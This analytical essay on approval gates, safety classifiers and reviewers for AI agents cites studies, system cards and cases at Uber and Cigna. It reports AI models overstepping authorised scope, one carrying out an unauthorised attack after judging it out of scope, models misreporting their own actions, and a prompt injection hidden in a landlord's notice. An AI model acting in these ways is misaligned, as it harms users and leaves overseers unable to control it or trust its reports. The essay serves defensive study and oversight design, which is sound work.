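With HiSentinel's help, one coding agent solved 22 of 50 software problems, up from 15 alone. On 100 tasks with important details removed, its success rate rose from 23% to 33%. In the first test, HiSentinel interrupted 242 times, and Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of the interruptions useful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. A simpler reviewer interrupted only 24 times, but just one interruption was useful, so interrupting less often did not mean it had better judgement.

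Zhao and colleagues also tried two simplified versions of HiSentinel that raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the interruptions that were needed. With these versions, the agent solved only 17 and 18 of the 50 problems, probably because a coding agent can often recognise bad advice and carry on, whereas a mistake the reviewer misses goes uncorrected. The differences amount to only four or five problems, so this is modest evidence that tuning a reviewer to interrupt less is risky.

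HiSentinel's weakness for safety is its definition of a useful interruption. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label thousands of proposed actions according to whether interrupting would make the agent more likely to complete its task. An agent asked to free disk space can complete the task by deleting the only backup, so by this test there is no reason to stop it. The criteria do allow a pause for missing authorisation, but only when the agent can't make progress without it, so they don't cover an agent whose login already lets it delete the backup.

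The training data could make this worse. Natural examples of necessary pauses were rare, so Zhao and colleagues added examples from real sessions in which a coding agent had stopped to ask its user something. These examples train HiSentinel to recognise moments when agents already stop to ask, but provide little training on the more dangerous moments when an agent should ask and doesn't.

Human reviewers also concentrated on actions that GPT-5.5 had marked for interruption, and rejected 570 of 2,252 interruptions as unnecessary. That probably made HiSentinel less annoying, but these checks were unlikely to catch harmful actions that GPT-5.5 had wrongly marked as fine.

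HiSentinel scored an unimpressive 65% to 66% on a separate safety test, where guessing scores 50%. The task was to classify records of agents' work on programs as safe or unsafe. The larger of HiSentinel's two versions did no better than a rival method that used the same underlying model without HiSentinel's training. The test may be somewhat unfair, because it covers whole records and HiSentinel was built to assess single actions before they run. Even so, training HiSentinel to help an agent finish its work didn't make it good at recognising danger.

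A developer could address this by giving each action two labels: whether an interruption would help the agent finish, and whether the owner should have had the chance to refuse. The replay method from *Calibration Is Not Control* could supply evidence for the second label. The developer would restore a disposable copy of the system to the moment before an action, let the action run, and check what was lost as well as whether the task was complete. In that study, trying the alternatives roughly doubled the resources needed to collect data, though a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a loss and make sure the copy would reveal it. For example, deleting an original file would look harmless if the test system had a backup that the real system lacked.

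## Can the actions that need approval be recognised in advance?

In a test, a developer can let an action run and then check what was lost, but during real work the decision about whether an action needs approval has to come before it runs. A classifier, an exemption from an interruption budget and a protected list all depend on sorting actions correctly in advance.

Sorting actions by whether they need approval works best when the reviewer can see what each action would change. Rules and classifiers that read only text miss much of the harm that the text doesn't reveal. A reviewer who knows exactly what an action would do must still decide whether the user agreed to it, and auto mode's classifier makes most of its known mistakes on this question.

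### One command in two projects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard way to do both. What "clean" deletes depends on the Makefile, a file of instructions stored with the project. In one project it deletes only the build folder, which the next step recreates, but in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history.

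| Sort by | Project where only build files go | Project where source code and history go | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command text | Allow | Allow | The text is identical, so the decision is too |
| Effect | Allow | Ask or block | Something has to discover the effect before it becomes permanent |
| Reversibility | Allow | Depends on whether another copy exists | The answer may lie outside the project |

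Sorting by effect also requires knowing what the user wanted, since someone might want to delete the source code. The same effect can be harmless or harmful depending on where it happens. Anthropic points out that uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak, so auto mode now checks the destination first.

Sorting actions by reversibility would produce fewer approval requests, but it ignores who is affected. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider both reversibility and who is affected. Their test measures how much unnecessary access a safeguard leaves open to an agent, weighting each unnecessary action by its potential harm.

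| | Affects only the user | Affects someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | 1 | 3 |
| Can't be undone | 9 | 27 |

Moving money also has a weight of 27, so one unnecessary payment counts as much as 27 unnecessary file reads. A company could use the bottom row as a first draft of its protected list. It would need to add some reads, such as those that expose passwords, because reads usually get the lowest weight but nobody can undo the exposure.

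The weights don't show which actions are unnecessary. In one of the test's examples, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a standing rent payment. The notice contains a hidden instruction from an attacker to redirect a different payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same banking tool, so a rule based on the tool's name applies equally to both. Sharma and colleagues can label the rent change as necessary because their test comes with an answer key, which a real agent's user doesn't have.

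### What auto mode's classifier misses

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it published error rates for each stage of the mode's classifier. The first stage makes a quick decision, and the second reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overstepping missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
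| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

Adding the second stage raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, but the drop in false alarms makes it easier to justify. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would flag about nine of them, along with about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would block about eight, along with 40 harmless ones. If a company sent everything the first stage flagged to a person, she would have to review about 800 more requests than with both stages, for the chance to stop one more dangerous action, and she might well miss it.

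The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine misses out of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overstepping that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to everything the agent did. It could also mistake the user's earlier approval of a similar action for consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

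This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a few mandatory confirmations. If the classifier can already detect that an action would overwrite a repository's history, the harness can require the user's confirmation every time, without relying on the classifier to detect whether she has already consented. She would occasionally get an unnecessary prompt for something she had asked for.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks it had withheld. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld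 attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode's miss rates of 17% and 7% were measured on different kinds of actions, so they don't show that the rate has fallen. The 17% comes from agents that went too far while trying to help, often after the user had said something that sounded like permission. The 7% comes from Apollo's deliberately malicious attacks, which probably offered fewer false signs of consent. It also includes attacks that Anthropic had studied before improving the classifier, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the miss rate on real work. A fair comparison would run the improved classifier on the original 52 actions.

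### When the user's request is unclear

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested the classifier's weak point in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not. A prompt might leave open which items the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, the tasks involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out leftover files.

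The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised, with a plausible range of 74% to 87%. One reason is that auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions.

But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its decisions were almost unrelated to whether the user had authorised the action.

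Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. For the same reason, their result is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. They also had to decide for themselves what each ambiguous request authorised, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

A better classifier might not solve this problem. If a user says "cancel my job" and has three jobs running, the conversation may not show which one she means. The agent or the classifier can notice that the request is ambiguous, but only she can say which job she meant. The question "Which job?" would usually count as discretionary, so a developer who penalises or caps such questions discourages the agent from asking in the cases where the classifier is least able to help.

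### Running the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues address the Makefile problem by running the command first and deciding afterwards whether to keep its changes. Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated container and runs the command there with the network disconnected. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A language model reads a short report of these effects alongside the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the command's output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

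Caper was tested on 102 purpose-built tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task was paired with another that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What decides | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, every command runs | 71.6% | – |
| Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
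| Auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, reading only the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, also predicting the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, also seeing the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without seeing an action's effects, a reviewing model could be lenient and let most of the harm through, or strict and block most of the harmless twins. When the model predicted the effects, it prevented slightly more harm than when it observed them, but it was so uncertain that it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Observing the effects let it distinguish harmful actions from their harmless twins.

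In one case, a user asked for a database migration with the command "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which led the model to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration part of the command.

A stricter check can't replace this kind of evidence, because it may also block more routine actions. *Parallax* (2026), which tests a layered system for checking agents' actions, reports that the system blocked none of 50 routine actions on its default settings and 18 on its strictest. Most of the 18 blocks came from a classifier trained to spot hostile instructions in text, which wrongly flagged ordinary actions such as writing a file or sending an email.

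Caper performed best on a test that its own developers built around hidden effects, which Caper is designed to reveal. Its advantage was smaller on SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks with more varied harms. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approvals, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

The reviewing model also has to be good enough to use the evidence. When Wu and colleagues substituted a weaker model, giving it the report of effects cut its wrong blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report seems to have made the weaker model approve more actions, including ones it should have blocked.

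The more serious limitation is that Caper can only rehearse what happens inside its container. It can't try out a bank transfer, an email to a customer or a change to a remote database and then undo it. Many safety-critical actions are like these, so Caper can't rehearse some of the actions that most need approval. Wu and colleagues recommend combining Caper with human review when the stakes are high.

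### Disagreement over what is risky

Classifiers need correct answers to learn from and to be tested against, and people may not agree on which actions need approval. Turan, whose simulation of a tiring reviewer appeared earlier, had 125 coding actions labelled as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The three raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic measures how much several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

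κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If chance alone would make 40% of pairs agree, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that about 71% did.

A language model played all three raters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic rater called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they disagreed about whether at least 42 could run without approval. Some disagreement was to be expected, because Turan gave the raters different attitudes to risk and deliberately chose difficult actions. The 0.52 illustrates how much a label can depend on the rater's tolerance for risk, but it doesn't measure how much real engineers disagree.

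Turan also tested an automated guard against his own labels. The guard caught every dangerous action only when it also flagged nearly every safe one. His labels are open to dispute, since the majority view of the three simulated reviewers matched them only 74% of the time.

People agree much more about what a tool can do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three human annotators read the descriptions of 120 tools and recorded whether each one handled sensitive data and whether it affected anyone besides the user. They agreed with a kappa of 0.89. The raters and items differed from Turan's, so the kappas of 0.52 and 0.89 aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a company should describe its protected actions by their effects. Two engineers are more likely to agree that a command deletes a backup than that it is "high-risk",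 and someone with the authority to do so can then decide once that backups need protection.

A model that applied these categories made more mistakes than the human agreement might suggest. In a simulation, a rule forbidding one category of action failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools outside it. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it was also inconsistent about what five of them did. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that the amount of unnecessary access a safeguard allowed could change when they repeated the same questions.

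Users asked to decide in advance which actions need approval mostly deferred the decision. In the same study, 35 people each wrote rules for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 people chose it for all four categories.

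Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. The spending category, for example, covered both a ride to the airport that the user had requested and a lounge pass that she hadn't. An "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the pass, and a "never" rule would have blocked the ride. A broad category, like the text of a command, groups together actions that need different answers. But the study's participants then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them, so putting off the decision didn't improve it.

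### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent may have more information about its own action than any outside reviewer, because it has seen every earlier step and has read, or could read, the project's Makefile. Developers now test whether models use this information to stop and request approval, and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's flagship model in July. According to Tabbit's summary of OpenAI's results, Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions when operating a computer, 0.99 for high-risk communications and 0.93 for confirmations in general. If these scores are the share of cases in which Sol asked when it should have, its missed-request rates were 2%, 1% and 7%. That would be much better than the classifiers' results above, but an agent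 that makes 1,000 payments a month would still make about 20 without confirmation, which a company might not accept.

Purchases and messages are also easy to recognise as actions that need approval. According to the same summary, Sol went beyond the user's intentions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in some tests, though still rarely. A model can therefore confirm payments reliably and still overstep in situations that don't resemble those that usually call for confirmation.

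OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes Astra, the company's next flagship model, as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and less likely to make unauthorised transactions or destroy data. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and six days later it added a warning that not observing a failure doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

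The British government's AI Security Institute found worse behaviour in simulated cybersecurity tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs, the instructions explicitly ruled out anything not listed as in scope. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then did it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had specifically forbidden it.

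The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work. But Astra's reasoning shows that it classified the action correctly and took it anyway. Anyone relying on an agent to recognise such actions therefore also needs a check outside the model to stop them.

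OpenAI then said on September 28 that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In internal tests it had sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission. It had also given inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

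Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model showed less "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles.

GPT-6.1 Astra's failures to ask for approval are the closest thing to a real example of the worry that training agents to be persistent makes them less likely to ask. They aren't proof, because other changes to the model could be responsible. OpenAI hasn't said that training for persistence caused the failures, and it planned to investigate what did. It also hasn't released figures for how often the model failed to ask, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

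The inaccurate accounts make the failure to ask harder to detect. If an agent doesn't ask for approval and then misreports what it did, a user who reads only its final summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

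## Do organisations keep slow checks when speed is rewarded?

OpenAI cancelled its October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model sometimes carried on without asking. This shows that a company can choose the slower course, at least when it finds a serious problem before release. Most decisions about approvals attract far less attention, such as when a developer turns off a recurring prompt or a manager decides that one reviewer can do the work of two.

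Organisations often weaken slow checks when they reward speed, and this can happen without anyone deciding to accept more danger. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, which can't show how often organisations weaken checks because journalists and investigators look into failures far more than into checks that survived.

### Developers who turn the prompts off

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure gives equal weight to someone who once silenced the prompt for a harmless test command and someone who bypasses the prompts in every session.

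In June 2026, 49.5% of users had a rule that let shell commands skip the prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This measure is more informative than the quarter of sessions that began with prompts off, because a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

An obvious reason for developers to remove approval prompts is that they hope to finish more work. Anthropic's comparison of pull requests found a 25% gap in favour of auto mode users, which is weak evidence that they do finish more. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues that linked adopting coding agents to a lasting rise in merged pull requests. That study looked at whether developers used an agent at all, so it doesn't show what removing the prompts adds.

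A manager can see extra pull requests within a week, but the harm from a skipped check may never happen, or may happen months later to another team. The same paper cites Gao and colleagues, who found that developers merged pull requests co-written with AI faster, and with fewer comments and reviews, than those written only by humans. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, but a team cutting corners would produce the same pattern.

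### Habit and deadlines

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115. One interviewee said that when he has three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." He generates the code, tests it and ships it. Another worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and after a while "I stopped caring".

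In the survey, 33.6% of those asked about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that a tool shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust. This applies to any product that uses past clicks to learn what to approve next.

The study doesn't establish that habit and pressure outweigh trust, because no question compared them. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers. Trust does play some part, since nearly a third of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 57% said they were readier to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted.

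In the survey, more than three-quarters of respondents said they read requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 31% said they took more care at work than on personal projects. So people try to save their attention for what matters. But the interviewee with three hours left was describing work, and developers in his position usually don't set their own deadlines.

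### The brake delay in Uber's test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

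| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", losing track of her earlier movement each time |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any hard braking |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gently |
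| 0.02 | The operator began steering |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over. But the car didn't tell the operator that a pause had begun, even though Uber was relying on the operator to step in.

Removing the pause alone would probably have changed little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase. If the car had braked as hard as the software allowed from the moment it detected the emergency, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph, going by the speeds it recorded. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference,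 so the car lacked a second system that might have stopped it sooner.

Uber had also weakened the human check. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made logging easier and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. Fortune (2018), relaying a New York Times report, says Uber made the change despite safety concerns.

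The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for nearly a third of the trip. She had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her footage, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors.

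Press reports suggest that Uber also had targets that discouraged caution. According to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, Uber tracked the miles between human interventions, between takeovers in critical situations, and between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* says the cars were missing a target of 13 miles per intervention in March 2018, while Boing Boing (2018) gives 13 miles as the average they achieved, although both were summarising the same New York Times investigation. Boing Boing adds that the Arizona team hoped to give Uber's new chief executive a ride with no human interventions.

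Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites two anonymous sources who claimed Uber had tuned the braking to react less to unidentified objects. None of this proves that a target caused the pause or the loss of the second operator, and NTSB doesn't list targets among the causes. The reports do show that Uber used miles per intervention, which has the same flaw as a count of interruptions because it improves when the operator stops watching as well as when the car drives better.

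An approval gate is safer than the setup in Uber's car, because the agent has to wait for an answer. Uber's operator had to notice the danger unprompted and act within seconds. She was more like a user who has turned off the prompts and plans to interrupt the agent if something looks wrong. False alarms are also more serious on a road, where a needless emergency stop can cause a crash, than for a developer, who loses half a minute to a needless prompt.

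### Signatures at 1.2 seconds each

At the American health insurer Cigna, the human step was a doctor's formal approval. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which checks whether Cigna will pay for the test or treatment on a claim given the patient's diagnosis. When the system found a mismatch, former employees said, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

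Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 20,000 hours, which is full-time work for roughly 60 doctors over those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, told the reporters that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

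Before PXDX, Cigna had been paying many small claims without looking at them, because an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. PXDX made refusing these claims cheap, so it did more than weaken an existing careful review. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to reject 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, and the batch signature supplied one on paper.

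An organisation can't easily see the mistakes such a system makes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He lost his first appeal, but an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so if it wrongly refused 1,000 patients, it would hear from about 50 at that rate. ProPublica doesn't report how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and many may have been correct.

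Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said its PXDX system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care because the reviews come after treatment. It also said the description of doctors rejecting claims unexamined was "incorrect". In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denied in a court filing that PXDX is an "algorithm".

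Six patients sued over the denials. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of their case continue. MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025) reports that he allowed the claim that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty to act in members' interests, but dismissed a claim for wrongful denial of benefits. He also dismissed the claims of three patients whose cases, according to Cigna, hadn't gone through PXDX. As Courthouse News explains, a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible, so the order doesn't settle whether Cigna did anything wrong.

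Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong report that Debby Day, a former medical director, said her managers cared more about speed than about being right. Her complaint was about cases that nurses had flagged, which went through a different process from PXDX. Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading More on Cigna's Reviews of Claims* reports her claim that speed affected raises and bonuses, and Cigna's reply that it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors. Cigna also said its doctors may not "rubber stamp" nurses' denials, as quoted in Angry Bear's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*.

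If the former employees are right, a company can still require a signature after the people signing have stopped examining what they approve. That could easily happen to an approval gate. The comparison is weaker on motive, because Cigna saved money whenever it refused a claim, while a company gains nothing when its agent deletes a database. A patient can also appeal a refusal and get the money back, as van Terheyden did, whereas the loss of an only backup is permanent.

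### A check that Amazon reportedly added

Amazon may have added a slow check while AI agents were making the work around it faster. According to a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times in March 2026, the company has "reportedly said" that senior engineers must sign off their junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes. This is thin, second-hand evidence, because the column gives no further explanation from Amazon and doesn't specify when the rule began, which changes it covers or how closely senior engineers read them.

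Announcing such a rule is easier than keeping it. Suppose a team submits 100 AI-assisted changes a week and a senior engineer spends 30 minutes reviewing each one. That takes 50 hours, more than one person's working week. If output rises by 25% and the company adds no reviewers, the same 50 hours allow only 24 minutes per change, a fifth less than before, even though the rule is still in place.

Human review is also expensive enough for budget-holders to notice. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable cost, and tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for) another 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving the oversight would cut the variable cost by about 36%, while halving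 the price of tokens would cut it by about 11%. The estimate covers one kind of agent, and Pan's company sells to businesses that are building such systems.

Pan advises asking what risk each checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does. He adds that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. A checkpoint that protects a database might produce one refusal a year, so an organisation that judged checkpoints by refusals per dollar would remove it among the first.

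### A release decision

Uber counted miles between interventions and Cigna counted cases per doctor. Both numbers are easy to collect, but neither measures what a hurried or absent reviewer let through. A company that wants its agent to interrupt people less can require every report of the number of interruptions to include the missed-request rate and the catch rate, and refuse to release a new version if either rate gets worse.

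Suppose a company uses copies of its own systems to test its current agent and a possible replacement. The tests include 200 actions that need approval. The company also plants 100 dangerous requests among those its reviewers receive from each agent.

| | Current version | Candidate | Repaired candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 100 tasks | 60 | 24 | 27 |
| Actions that needed approval but ran without a request | 4 of 200 (2%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
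| Planted dangers that reviewers rejected | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Dangerous actions stopped overall | 39% | 47% | 49% |

The candidate interrupts people 60% less often, and its reviewers catch more, but its missed-request rate has tripled, so the rule blocks the release. A product manager could fairly object that the candidate stops more dangerous actions overall (47% compared with 39%) and that delay leaves customers with the worse version.

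The company should still wait in this case if the repair is quick. The reviewers' improvement may fade once they get used to the shorter queue, and even an excellent reviewer can't refuse an action the agent never asks about. The repaired agent also still interrupts people 55% less often than the current version, and it stops slightly more of the dangerous actions than the first candidate does. If the repair would take months, a reasonable compromise is to release the candidate and have the harness block the kinds of action the candidate failed to ask about.

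The rule needs a margin for chance, because if two versions are equally safe, luck alone will make at least one of the two safety figures look worse in up to three-quarters of comparisons. The company needs to set this margin before the test, for example at a rise of two percentage points in the missed-request rate. Even the rise from 4 misses to 12 could conceivably be luck, so someone should also read the missed cases one by one. The company will probably learn more from them than from the percentages.

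For actions on the protected list, the margin should be zero, so a single missed request should block the release. Passing this test doesn't prove that an agent never misses a request, because an agent that misses none in 300 tests could still have a true missed-request rate of up to about 1%.

### How a team could game the figures

A team that badly wants to release the candidate has several ways to make it pass.

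| Trick | Effect | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide after the test that eight of the missed actions never needed approval | 12 misses in 200 become 4 in 192, about the same rate as the current version's | Fix the list of actions before the test |
| Add 300 easy cases that neither version misses | The rise in the missed-request rate shrinks from 4 points to 1.6, within the margin | Report each kind of action separately |
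| Plant only obvious dangers | The catch rate rises although the reviewers are no better | Have someone outside the team write the planted requests |
| Tell reviewers to refuse almost everything during the test | The catch rate approaches 100% | Count the harmless requests they refuse as well |
| Let every release get worse by 1.9 points | After five releases, the missed-request rate has gone from 2% to 11.5% | Compare each version with a fixed baseline |
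| Pack several questions into one message | Interruptions fall but people spend as long answering | Measure the time people spend |

A team could use most of these tricks without feeling dishonest. Someone who has worked for months on a new version will easily believe that eight awkward cases were mislabelled, and one or two may have been.

### Who gets to change the checks

Companies also need to keep protected requests out of people's productivity targets. If an engineer's task clock keeps running while she waits for a database owner to decide, asking makes her look slower. A quota of decisions per hour gives the owner a reason to decide without reading the request carefully. The company can stop the clock during the wait and exclude protected decisions from any quota. An engineer who is behind schedule might then make needless protected requests to gain time, so the company should look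 into any unexplained rise in them.

Someone outside the product team should control the protected list, the planted requests and the release rule, much as a reviewer is kept separate from whoever gains from an action. Part of this is already possible, because Anthropic lets administrators fix the default mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. But central control doesn't guarantee caution. Garner Health used the same kind of setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, partly to avoid maintaining lists of permitted commands by hand.

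Uber made changes of this kind after the crash. Until then, its head of operations had also been its safety manager. Uber created a safety department, moved the operator training and operational safety teams into it, and made those teams independent of the people developing and testing the cars. It gave every employee a way to request a stop to testing. It also restored the second operator, added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and removed the pause before emergency braking. Uber said that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms. But at the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, so the new arrangements had not yet operated under pressure to run more cars.
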